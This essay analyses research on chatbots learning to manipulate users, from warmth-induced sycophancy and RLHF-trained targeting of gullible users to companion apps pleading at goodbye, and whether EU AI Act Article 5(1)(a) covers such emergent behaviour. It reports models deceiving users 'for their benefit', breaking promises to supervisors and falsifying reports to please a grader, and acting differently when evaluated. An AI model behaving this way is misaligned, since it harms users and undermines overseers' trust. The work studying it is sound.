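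The warmer models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The originals got 4 to 35 percent wrong, depending on the task.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
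| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The study's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase for the question alone was only 7.4 points. That is still substantial, because many of the original error rates were low. The gap was widest for sad users, who are among the people most likely to use a companion app.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether any retraining would have raised error rates in the same way. They trained three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a terse, neutral style. The effect on error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so the warmth itself probably caused the earlier increase. The researchers suggest that people who want to seem kind often avoid contradicting others, and that a model trained on human writing learns the two habits together.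 Scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests barely changed, except that the smallest model's knowledge score fell.

When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed models to be warm without training them for it, accuracy also fell, though less consistently. The drop reached 14 points for one model when the user held a false belief. The example app's written instructions also describe a warm and supportive character. Its maker clearly intends the warmth, but the instructions could make the app endorse a user's bad business plan even though nobody there wanted that.

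The side effect may be avoidable. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training also makes models easier to talk into harmful output, a weakness that did not show up in the refusal test used by Ibrahim and colleagues. Cheung and Yang reduced this weakness by rewriting the users' side of the training conversations to be disagreeable and pairing it with warm, calming replies. This suggests that some of the weakness comes from the choice of training examples.

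### From the laboratory to a product

Both experiments give good evidence that training caused the manipulation, because each compares a model with its own earlier version. They also make the behaviour foreseeable. Since late 2024, anyone training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings could have read that a few susceptible users may be enough to teach it to manipulate. The maker of the example app is therefore at least at stage two, even if its engineers haven't read the paper.

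Neither experiment can show that a particular product manipulates people. Companies combine many rewards and run their own checks, and real users may rate replies differently from simulated ones. The studies also could not have harmed anyone, because the users were language models and the questions came from test sets.

Williams and colleagues cited a study with human participants as support, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025). It had people judge a model's answers within a few minutes, and reported that RLHF made the model better at convincing them without making it more accurate. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since weakened that support by finding serious flaws in the setup, described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In one task the model answered questions about long stories, but the software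 had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked the information needed. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could only reward answers that sounded convincing.

When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They reran only one setting and did not repeat the part with human judges. Carroll is also an author of the Williams paper, so he was criticising evidence that supported his own earlier argument. He still accepts that training on users' feedback, rather than paid annotators' ratings, creates an incentive to mislead and has done so in real products.

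El and Zou (2025) provide independent support in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small models on the messages that most of a simulated audience of shoppers, voters or social media users preferred. Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. For example, the share of one model's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3 to 2.6 percent. The largest relative increase was in social media disinformation, which rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of one model's posts but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent of the other's. When real people compared pairs of product descriptions, they chose the trained model's version 56 percent of the time. This confirms that training improved the models' salesmanship, but the experiment did not test whether anyone was misled.

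Evidence from real products is thinner. The Meta chatbot that learned to say goodbye too often shows that training on real users' reactions can produce a habit nobody planned. Han and colleagues also report that the same version scored 16 percent lower on helpfulness, and that hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta refined its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 generations. Seven of eight newly released models increased engagement, and the best result was a 19.4 percent gain in engagement depth. These figures confirm that companies train companion-like products for engagement at scale, but they don't show whether manipulation contributed to the gains.

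*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat logs of real users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. They also continued longer after the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. But people already absorbed in a chatbot may both invite such messages and keep talking longer, so the logs cannot show whether these messages prolonged the conversations.

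### A goal or a learned correlation

Williams and colleagues ran several variants of the therapy setting in which half of the users were gameable. These variants help to test whether a model that encourages only gullible users to gamble has a plan, as a salesman who pressured only his gullible customers plainly would.

In one variant, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target the gullible. Liking red does not make anyone easier to persuade, so the model needed only a cue that correlated with reward, not an understanding of vulnerability. Targeting alone is therefore weak evidence of a goal, though it doesn't rule one out, because a system with a plan would exploit the same cue.

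Another variant gave both groups of users identical opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with the others. This could mean that the model was testing users to see who was gameable, or that it was reacting to encouraging replies.

In the booking setting, the model turned to discouragement when lying was no longer rewarded, which looks more like planning. A system that changes tactics to reach the same end is a better candidate for intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense. But the change happened during training, not within a conversation. The filter had removed the lies from the approved examples and left the discouraging remarks, so a model that merely imitated the remaining examples would have changed in the same way.

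Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and often showed a willingness to deceive people for their supposed benefit. This would be evidence of an intent to manipulate if the reasoning could be taken at face value, but the researchers don't draw that conclusion because earlier work has found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer.

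A better test is to change what a model believes about its reward and see whether its behaviour changes to match. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. During this training, an automated grader scores the model's work. A model that tries to do what its developers want behaves the same as one that tries to satisfy the grader, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The study therefore invented a conflict between what the developers wanted and what the grader rewarded.

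They made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented memos, articles and similar documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents showed a model acting on the preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Each copy then received a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking the promise.

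| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The promise-breaking depended so heavily on what the grader was said to want that it does not look like a fixed habit. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports. In a larger set of tests on harmless questions of programming style, later versions of the model also sided with the grader more often when it disagreed with users or with OpenAI's leadership. When users and leadership disagreed with each other, how often the model sided with each changed comparatively little during training.

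The behaviour followed the model's beliefs about what would be rewarded, which is stronger evidence of something like a goal than targeting is. Højmark and colleagues leave open whether such a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Their evidence for the trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. They also note that a model may reason about graders when it writes code but rely on simple habits of pleasing people when it chats.

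A program did the grading in their study, but users rate the example app themselves, so the app's conflict is between what users reward in the moment and what is good for them. The app's maker could still adapt the method. It could train one copy on documents saying that the reward favours keeping users in the chat, and another on documents saying that it favours letting them go to bed, then compare how often each copy pleads. A large difference would suggest that the app adjusts its pleading to what it has learned about its reward. A small difference could mean that the pleading is only a habit, but Højmark and colleagues warn that it could also mean the documents failed to change what the model believed.

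## Companion apps that hold users back at goodbye

The example app's pleading has so far been an assumption, because the experiments with simulated users concerned other kinds of manipulation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) looked for such pleading in six commercial companion apps. When users said goodbye, five of the apps put emotional pressure on them in 37 percent of replies, and the sixth never did. Follow-up experiments showed that such replies make people stay longer, but the researchers could not establish why the apps produce them.

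### Twelve hundred goodbyes

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app. De Freitas and colleagues searched chat logs for 60 farewell phrases, including abbreviations such as "gtg". These phrases appeared in 23 percent of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12 percent of conversations in two newer datasets. The share rose above half in some of the longest conversations. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, and De Freitas says in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that an app earning money from engagement is "tempted to leverage" that moment.

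GPT-4o played the users in the paper's main sample of 1,200 farewells to real apps, which the abstract describes as "real farewells". It made small talk for four exchanges and then sent a set phrase such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers sorted the replies into six tactics, with very high agreement.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
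|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Claiming to be hurt by the departure | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing the user to answer a question | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Offering something the user would miss | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
| Restraining the user, usually in a described action | Grabbing the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 13% |
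| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on with the conversation | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies used several tactics. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59 percent of its replies, Talkie in 57 percent, Replika in 31 percent, Character.AI in 26.5 percent and Chai in 13.5 percent. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none.

The 37 percent figure depends on a broad definition of manipulation. The most common tactic includes remarks that a friend might make when someone leaves. If only claims of hurt and attempts at restraint are counted, the total is at most 129 of the five apps' 1,000 replies, or about 13 percent. The example app's remark that it will be lonely would still count.

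For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had had romantic relationships with chatbots as young adults, most of whom shared excerpts from their chats. One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but its farewell made her "second-guess everything". Another was visiting her boyfriend when her Character.AI companion sent jealous notifications to her phone, including "I could be better". A third had an AI boyfriend who blocked her during arguments, and winning him back used up her free daily messages, after which she had to pay. The sample is too small and self-selected to show how common such experiences are.

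### What a plea does to the person leaving

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies copied from the audit, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange with an invented app and rated the app and its maker on 100-point scales.

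| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent in the chat afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app | Company is liable | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 58 | 17 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 64 | 17 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 76 | 37 |
| Pressing for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 61 | 20 |
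| Leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 66 | 16 |
| Claim of hurt | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 76 | 31 |

Press reports often repeat the paper's finding that manipulation increased engagement "up to 14-fold". That figure is the increase in the number of messages people sent after the "one more thing" reply, from a base of about one message for every four people. The same reply kept people an average of 82 seconds longer. It also almost requires an answer, and participants typically wrote something like "Sure what is it?"

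Still, the experiment recorded what people did, whereas most of the evidence on flattery concerns opinions and stated intentions. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants wrote again after a manipulative reply. Participants repeated that they were leaving in three quarters of these conversations and answered politely in 43 percent. One participant, whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm, offered to talk again after eight that evening. The main weakness is that the researchers told everyone when to say goodbye. Someone who wants to sleep might respond differently, and nobody has measured the effect of hearing such pleas every night for months.

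Participants also rated how they had felt just after Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why the "one more thing" reply worked. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five replies, but not the extra time, which suggests that annoyed people sent quick retorts. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, those who received the "one more thing" reply were markedly more curious than those who received a neutral goodbye, but they expected no more enjoyment from continuing. The reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

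Participants who read the exchanges rated all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral one. Replies that used restraint or claimed hurt also made them much more likely to say they would quit the app and that its maker deserved to be sued. These answers measure public opinion, not whether a court would find the company liable. The "one more thing" reply held people longest, yet it didn't make participants more likely to say they would quit or that the company deserved to be sued. In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas says that people are poor at detecting this tactic, but the ratings suggest that people can recognise it when asked and don't mind it much.

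The example app's maker rewards next-day return, which the farewell study did not measure. If a claim of loneliness makes people want to quit, it might lower the app's score on a release test based on return. But people who read one exchange with an invented app have no attachment to it, and an attached user may respond to the same plea by coming back. So the app's two-point gain in return is possible, but the study does not establish it.

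### Why the sentence does not reveal its source

A companion that types "Please don't leave, I need you!" may be following a written instruction to act clingy, or its training may have rewarded replies that kept people talking. The model may also be imitating lovers in the novels and chat logs it learned from. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) point out in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* that human-like qualities often arise in language models without deliberate design, and that developers may not fully control them. The user may also have asked for a possessive partner, or chosen a character that another user wrote that way.

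De Freitas and colleagues end by listing how the behaviour arises, and whether designers know about it, as open questions. Elsewhere they write as if they knew the answers, saying that some platforms "actively exploit" farewells and taking Flourish's clean record as support for the idea that a company's design intent shapes its app's behaviour. The evidence supports the more cautious position. Flourish differed from the other apps in its purpose, its corporate form and its lack of paid extras, so its record cannot isolate a cause, though it does show that a companion app can let users leave without trying to keep them.

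In the audit, the researchers made a new Replika profile for every conversation, and GPT-4o only made small talk, so neither role-play by the user nor a character written by a stranger is likely to explain Replika's 31 percent. The remaining possible causes are instructions, rewards and imitation. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters from the screen. Users write many of the characters on such platforms, so some of the pleading may have come from the character descriptions.

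Chen and Hiniker report that when a young woman tried to break up with her companion on Character.AI, it answered, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." A user had based the character on a mentally ill man in a novel that the woman did not know well. Read alone, the threat looks like an extreme retention tactic, but it may have been faithful to the book, the platform's training may have made it more likely, or both. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are "designed to hold onto" users. Their interviews and chat excerpts show companions trying to keep users from leaving, but they had no records that could show whether the companions were designed to do so.

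Several kinds of record could settle the question, and the company holds nearly all of them.

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| System prompts and character descriptions, including old versions | Whether anyone asked for clinginess, and whether it was the company or a user |
| Reward definitions and labelling rules | Whether training treated a user's departure as a failure |
| Saved versions of the model from each stage of training | Whether pleading was already there after imitation or grew once rewards came in |
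| Release tests | Whether the company chose a version that pleaded more, and which results managers saw |
| Internal messages | Whether anyone noticed the pleading, and what they decided to do |

Experiments on these materials would be more informative than reading them. An expert could test the effect of a prompt by deleting its clingy lines, sending the same 200 goodbyes and counting the pleas again. Comparing versions of the model from before and after preference training would test the effect of the reward. Such tests may find several causes, because a reward can amplify pleas that the model first learned from fiction.

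Outsiders usually need a lawsuit to obtain these records. Kentucky has sued Character.AI. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reports in *„Tremuram, plângeam, respiram greu”* that the company filed for bankruptcy in mid-October 2026.

### Companies that sought retention openly

Some companies have published their aims or had their instructions exposed. The clearest example is Chai's 2023 paper, in which Irvine and colleagues wrote that engagement was the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot. Their system lengthened conversations by up to 70 percent. They also chose to have the underlying model imitate fiction, fine-tuning it on novels because ordinary dialogue had made it bland.

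The labelling rule used by Irvine and colleagues shows how a general aim can favour pleading. The most effective version marked the last two replies before a user left as failures. If a chatbot answered "good night" with "sleep well", its reply would usually be marked a failure because the user then left, while a plea that drew two more messages would count as a success. The rule would have this effect even if nobody at Chai had thought about goodbyes. Irvine and colleagues do not report whether pleading increased.

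The paper also shows that prolonging a conversation and getting users to return the next month are different goals. A reward for continued conversation lengthened chats by 24 percent and raised thirty-day retention by 12 percent. A reward for replies that users did not ask to regenerate lengthened chats by only 4 percent but raised retention by 25 percent. A company that wants users to return therefore has some reason not to pressure them to stay when they say goodbye.

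Two years later, of the five apps that pleaded with users at goodbye, Chai's did so least. The company may have changed its methods since 2023, so the audit does not clear the earlier system. But it suggests that a company's open pursuit of engagement is weak evidence of how its app will respond when users say goodbye. Chai's paper also documents only an aim to retain users, not to plead with them.

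Elon Musk's company xAI released Ani, a companion character for its Grok chatbot, in July 2025. The evidence about Ani concerns its personality. Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion* traces the character's instructions to an X user, who posted what they claimed was the original text. The version in *xAI Ani System Prompt* casts the model as a girlfriend in a codependent relationship who is "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and expects the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* treats the instructions as xAI's own. In Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok’s new companion feature*, a reporter left the app for a while and came back to the line "Time moves so slowly when you're not here."

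If the leaked text is genuine, someone at xAI asked for a character who would talk like that. The description of a jealous girlfriend doesn't show whether they wanted to keep subscribers in the app or only to entertain them. The instructions for another Grok persona leave less doubt about intent. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes instructions that came to light in August 2025, including those for a "crazy conspiracist". Social Media Today quotes a line from them that mildly directs the persona to prolong conversations: "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate."

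### The same words from a different source

De Freitas and colleagues scripted Jessie's pleas by copying them from apps without knowing what had produced them there, but the pleas still kept people in the chat longer. Someone who reads "I need you" at bedtime faces the same pressure whether an employee wrote the line or training produced it. An effect-based rule would treat the two cases alike, as would a list of banned techniques such as Washington State's if it covered the plea. A rule that requires intent might treat them differently.

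Users' beliefs about the source may matter more than the source itself. According to a summary of the farewell research in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they perceive an intent to manipulate. But knowing that a machine wrote the words offers only limited protection. IBTimes UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered* describes a married Danish man who tried to leave a character on Perchance, a role-play site. The character begged him, "Keep me anyway". He knew software had generated the messages, but part of him felt that someone he loved was pleading with him, and he slept badly after the breakup.

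Role-play is the strongest reason to treat identical words differently. A user who writes a possessive character has asked for possessive lines, and a plea to stay may be part of the story they wanted. This difference depends on the user's consent, not the company's intent. That consent also has limits. The woman whose companion threatened suicide had chosen the character because he seemed like a gentleman, and the threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship. A user who says they need to sleep has usually stepped out of the story, even if they wrote the character.

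The farewell study has been available since August 2025, so the maker of the example app could have read that companion apps plead with users who say goodbye. That puts the maker at stage two for the pleading as well as the flattery. It could also have applied the study's method to its own transcripts, searching for farewell phrases and reading 200 of the replies, which would take one employee a few days. A maker that still hasn't noticed the pleading would struggle to argue that checking was too burdensome.

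## The EU AI Act: "with the objective, or the effect"

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative AI systems even if nobody meant them to manipulate. Article 5(1)(a) applies to systems that use manipulative techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour, so a company cannot avoid the ban just by showing that the manipulation emerged unintentionally in training. But the article also requires significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, which is the main obstacle to applying the ban to an app that pleads with users at bedtime.

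*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) contains the fullest interpretation of the article so far. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published the guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the prohibition began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the article means.

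### Four conditions

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. A company places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. This means that they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
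4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

According to the Commission, there must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counts this link as a fifth condition.

The example app easily meets the first condition. Its maker is a provider, because it develops the app and places it on the market, and probably also a deployer, because it runs the service. The Act exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The maker's release tests, which compare versions on thousands of actual users, would therefore probably fall within the Act.

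### From purpose to effect

The Commission's original proposal, from 2021, covered only subliminal techniques, which influence people without their noticing, and only systems that used them "in order to" distort behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, legislators added manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups, and financial harm during the negotiations, and extended the ban to systems that had the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that was not their objective.

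The 2021 version would not have covered the example app, because users can read its pleas and because nobody introduced them in order to distort behaviour. Neither reason is enough to exclude the app under the final text.

However, the word "purposefully" was added along with the new techniques. If it requires a person with a purpose, the effect test would add little, because a technique that nobody intended would fail the second condition before the third was considered. The test would still cover a designer who wrote a clingy goodbye to make a character lifelike, without meaning to keep anyone up late, but it would not cover emergent manipulation.

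The Commission avoids this result in paragraph 67 of the guidelines by judging purpose by the technique itself. It describes purposefully manipulative techniques as those that "are designed or objectively aim" to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy and free choice. In this sense, a plea made when the user says goodbye aims to keep the user, whatever its maker intended. The Commission adds that nobody needs to have intended harm.

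A defence lawyer could argue that Article 5 doesn't cover unintended manipulation, because "purposefully" ordinarily describes someone's state of mind. The lawyer could also cite paragraph 57, where the Commission calls for a narrow reading of the article because breaches carry the highest fines in the Act. But under the article the AI system "deploys" the techniques, so the purpose need not belong to a human. Legislators who wanted to exempt unintended manipulation would also have had little reason to add the word "effect". These are good replies, though the Court of Justice could still prefer the narrower reading.

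The Commission treats deceptive techniques as a separate category, to which "purposefully" does not apply. It defines them as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour. A chatbot's claim that it will be lonely or its praise for a hopeless business plan might qualify.

### Manipulation that a system has learned

In paragraph 69, the European Commission writes that the ban also covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". It says a system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many instances of them, citing the paper by Carroll and colleagues on manipulation from AI systems. It adds that a system may also manipulate people to "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. This happened when Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated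 users' approval.

Paragraph 73 extends the same reasoning to deception, which a system may learn simply because it improves performance on the task. One of the Commission's examples is a system that detects when someone is evaluating it, stops its undesired behaviour and resumes it once the evaluation is over.

Paragraph 69 also makes an exception for systems whose manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental". They do not count as deploying purposefully manipulative techniques, as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures wherever significant harm is reasonably likely. Paragraph 73 makes a similar allowance for chatbots that "hallucinate", or state falsehoods that nobody intended. The Commission is most willing to exempt them if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health.

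The Commission does not define "incidental". If it means rare, the example app's pleading does not qualify, because it happens at 300 of 1,000 goodbyes. The word can hardly mean unplanned, because every emergent behaviour would then qualify, including the gamed feedback that the Commission gives as an example of what the ban covers.

A more coherent reading is that behaviour is incidental if nothing in the system's training or selection favoured it. Factual slips such as a wrong date usually fit this description. The example app's overpraise and pleading would not count as incidental, because overpraise earned higher ratings and the version that pleaded more won the release test by bringing more users back. The extra errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found in models trained to sound warm are a harder case, since no reward had favoured agreeing with users' mistakes. A maker whose chatbot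 flatters only because of its warm style would have a better claim to the exception, provided the maker had also taken precautions.

### Whose objective, and whose behaviour

To meet the third condition, an authority can show either the objective or the effect. In paragraph 82, the Commission says that the objective may be the provider's, the deployer's or the system's own, "within the implicit objectives it may pursue". The phrase comes from the Act's definition of an AI system, which allows for implicit as well as explicit objectives. This idea of an objective is looser than Carroll and colleagues' definition of intent. To show that a chatbot had its own objective, an authority could adapt the experiment in which Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about its reward.

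An authority will rarely need to go that far. The Commission states in paragraph 76 that intent is not a necessary requirement, and in paragraph 83 that an intent to distort behaviour is sufficient but not necessary. The effect test requires a substantial impact on behaviour, more than a minor influence. Under paragraph 84, the distortion need not have happened yet, as long as the technique is capable of producing it, judged by existing scientific knowledge and what is known about the system's real-life impact.

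The Commission's example is a well-being chatbot whose provider wants to help people live healthily. The chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise excessively, without rest or water. Some users are likely to follow the advice and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack. The Commission concludes that the ban applies, even though the provider may not have intended any of this, because the chatbot can distort behaviour in a significantly harmful way and the provider has not taken appropriate measures to prevent it. On this reasoning, the ban does not require intent, but whether it applies depends partly on the provider's precautions.

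An authority also has to decide whose behaviour to examine. In paragraphs 80 and 81, the Commission borrows a test from EU consumer law, based on how a practice would affect an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and observant, but not perfectly rational. In *Compass Banca*, a 2024 case that the Commission cites, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions.

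A test based on the average user can miss manipulation when a chatbot treats people differently. It would find nothing wrong with the model that targeted only 2 percent of users in the Williams experiment. The Commission allows for this by letting authorities consider specific individuals if manipulation is highly personalised or harms a particular vulnerable group.

### Two companion apps

The Commission discusses two companion apps, only one of which falls under the ban. The app in paragraph 88 imitates human speech and emotion, makes its users emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour, and may cause significant harm, such as suicidal behaviour. The companion in paragraph 134 has a human-like design and responds to users' emotions, which makes them more engaged. The Commission places it outside the ban because it does nothing else that is reasonably likely to cause serious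 harm or unhealthy attachment.

The designs are nearly identical, and the examples differ in what happens to the users. The Commission stipulates the outcome in each case, while an authority facing a real app would have to find it out. Both examples establish that engagement alone is not unlawful under Article 5(1)(a), so an authority would have to show more than that an app brings people back.

The Act does not define significant harm either. In paragraph 92, the Commission lists factors that authorities can weigh:

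- how severe the harm is
- the context and any cumulative effects
- how many people it affects and how intensely
- how vulnerable they are
- how long it lasts and whether it is reversible

Short-term, reversible effects may count for less "unless they occur frequently". This exception could matter for the example app, whose users may hear a plea every night. The Commission also mentions that addictive design can lead to anxiety and depression and then to insomnia (paragraph 90).

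Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that the ban will reach this kind of harm. He accepts that the Act covers harm that accumulates over time, but worries that a chatbot can worsen someone's mental state over months or years through conversations that each look insignificant. Under the Commission's guidelines, authorities should consider cumulative effects, and the ban applies regardless of when the harm appears, which partly addresses his concern. Such cases are still hard to prove, because no single message need look manipulative and the person may have been unwell before the first conversation.

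### Does negligence come back in?

The Commission's emphasis on precautions raises the question of whether the ban is really based on effects. The Commission considers it "particularly relevant" whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate measures to avoid it (paragraph 94). It recommends transparency, user controls and compliance with industry standards (paragraph 95). It also excludes harm caused by outside factors that the provider could neither foresee nor control, such as events in a user's own life that lead to depression (paragraph 96).

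All this closely resembles the weighing of risk and burden in negligence, especially in paragraph 40, where the Commission expects providers to guard against manipulation by general-purpose chatbots as far as the measures are "feasible and proportionate". On this view, the word "effect" means that an authority does not have to prove intent, but it still has to prove carelessness.

The text of Article 5(1)(a) supports a stricter view. It mentions neither foreseeability nor precautions. The test is whether harm is "reasonably likely", which depends on the system and its users, not on how carefully the provider behaved. Precautions would still matter, because a safeguard that works makes harm less likely. But a provider whose safeguards failed would have no excuse, even if they had seemed reasonable. An authority can also act before anyone is harmed, whereas a person suing for negligence normally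 has to show an injury.

The exception in paragraph 69 of the guidelines applies only if the provider took precautions and the behaviour is merely incidental. A careful provider whose training rewarded pleading would meet only the first requirement, so the exception would not apply. It could still argue under paragraph 94 that the harm was unforeseeable. The Commission's test is therefore somewhat stricter than negligence, but much closer to negligence than to strict liability.

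The disagreement matters most for a maker at stage one, which has noticed nothing and has had no warning. Few makers can still claim to be in that position, because the regulator warned in its February 2025 guidelines that training on feedback can teach a system to manipulate and that companion apps can make people dependent. A company selling a companion app in the EU would now struggle to call either risk unforeseeable.

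### The example app under each condition

The example app has two habits, which differ in how well they fit the conditions.

| Condition | Pleading at bedtime | Praise for quitting a job |
|---|---|---|
| On the EU market | Met | Met |
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably met: the plea aims to keep the user, and the claim of loneliness may mislead | Arguable: the praise is misleading, but it is less clear that it aims to influence a decision |
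| Material distortion | Doubtful for a few extra minutes, stronger if the user becomes dependent | Plausible if the praise tips the decision |
| Significant harm | Weak unless lost sleep or dependence builds up | Strong if the user loses their livelihood |
| Causal link | Measurable across many users, hard to show for one | Hard to show, because the user already planned to quit |

The case against the pleading is weakest on harm. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a claim of hurt kept people in the chat an average of only 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye. At that rate, nightly pleas would keep a user chatting for less than three extra hours a year. That average could hide a few people who stay up far too late, and the experiment cut everyone off after ten minutes. But an authority would need evidence about those people, and nobody has yet collected it.

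The maker's internal test at stage three shows a different effect, with the pleas raising the number of returning users from 40 to 42 in 100. If the pleas drove nobody away, about one in 21 of the returning users came back because of them, but nobody could say which ones. A case could still succeed, because the article covers groups and the authority has to show only that harm is reasonably likely. But returning to an app is not harmful in itself, so the authority would have to connect the extra visits to dependence, lost sleep or some other serious harm, and the maker's test measured none of these.

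In the overpraise case, the harm is easier to establish than its cause. Someone who resigns and has no income has suffered significant financial harm, which the ban covers. But this user was planning to quit before the app praised the plan. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues do not settle whether the praise caused the resignation, because they did not cover major decisions such as leaving a job. An authority would get better evidence by comparing many users who discussed similar plans with the app, with and without the overpraise.

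None of the entries in the table depends on what the maker knows, so they remain the same at all three stages, but the maker's excuses weaken. At stage one, it can argue that it could not have foreseen the behaviour. Whether that argument succeeds depends on whether the Court of Justice follows the guidelines or reads the article more strictly. At stage two, published research makes the argument hard to sustain, and the maker has no precautions to point to. At stage three, the managers have seen that the pleas bring users back and have kept them for that reason. An authority could reasonably say that the maker now has the objective of influencing users' behaviour through pleas, so the authority would not need to rely on effect.

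Even at stage three, the ban applies only if the fourth condition holds. If the pleas cause nothing worse than an occasional late night, the managers' deliberate choice does not breach Article 5(1)(a). But if the same pleas make users so dependent that some become suicidal, a maker may be in breach even if it never noticed.

### Children and other protected groups

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also covers objective and effect, and requires significant harm. But an authority does not have to show that the system appreciably impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because the law assumes that people in these groups are less able to protect themselves. In paragraph 116, the Commission gives the example of a system that simulates human emotions in conversations with children,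 fostering unhealthy attachment and manipulating how long they keep using it.

If the example app attracts teenagers, this is the easier route for an authority. It is less useful for adults. The Commission says in paragraph 109 that loneliness does not count as a specific social or economic situation, since anyone may experience it, although exploiting it can still breach Article 5(1)(a). The gullible users the model singled out in the Williams experiment would not be a protected group either, unless their gullibility resulted from age, disability or social situation.

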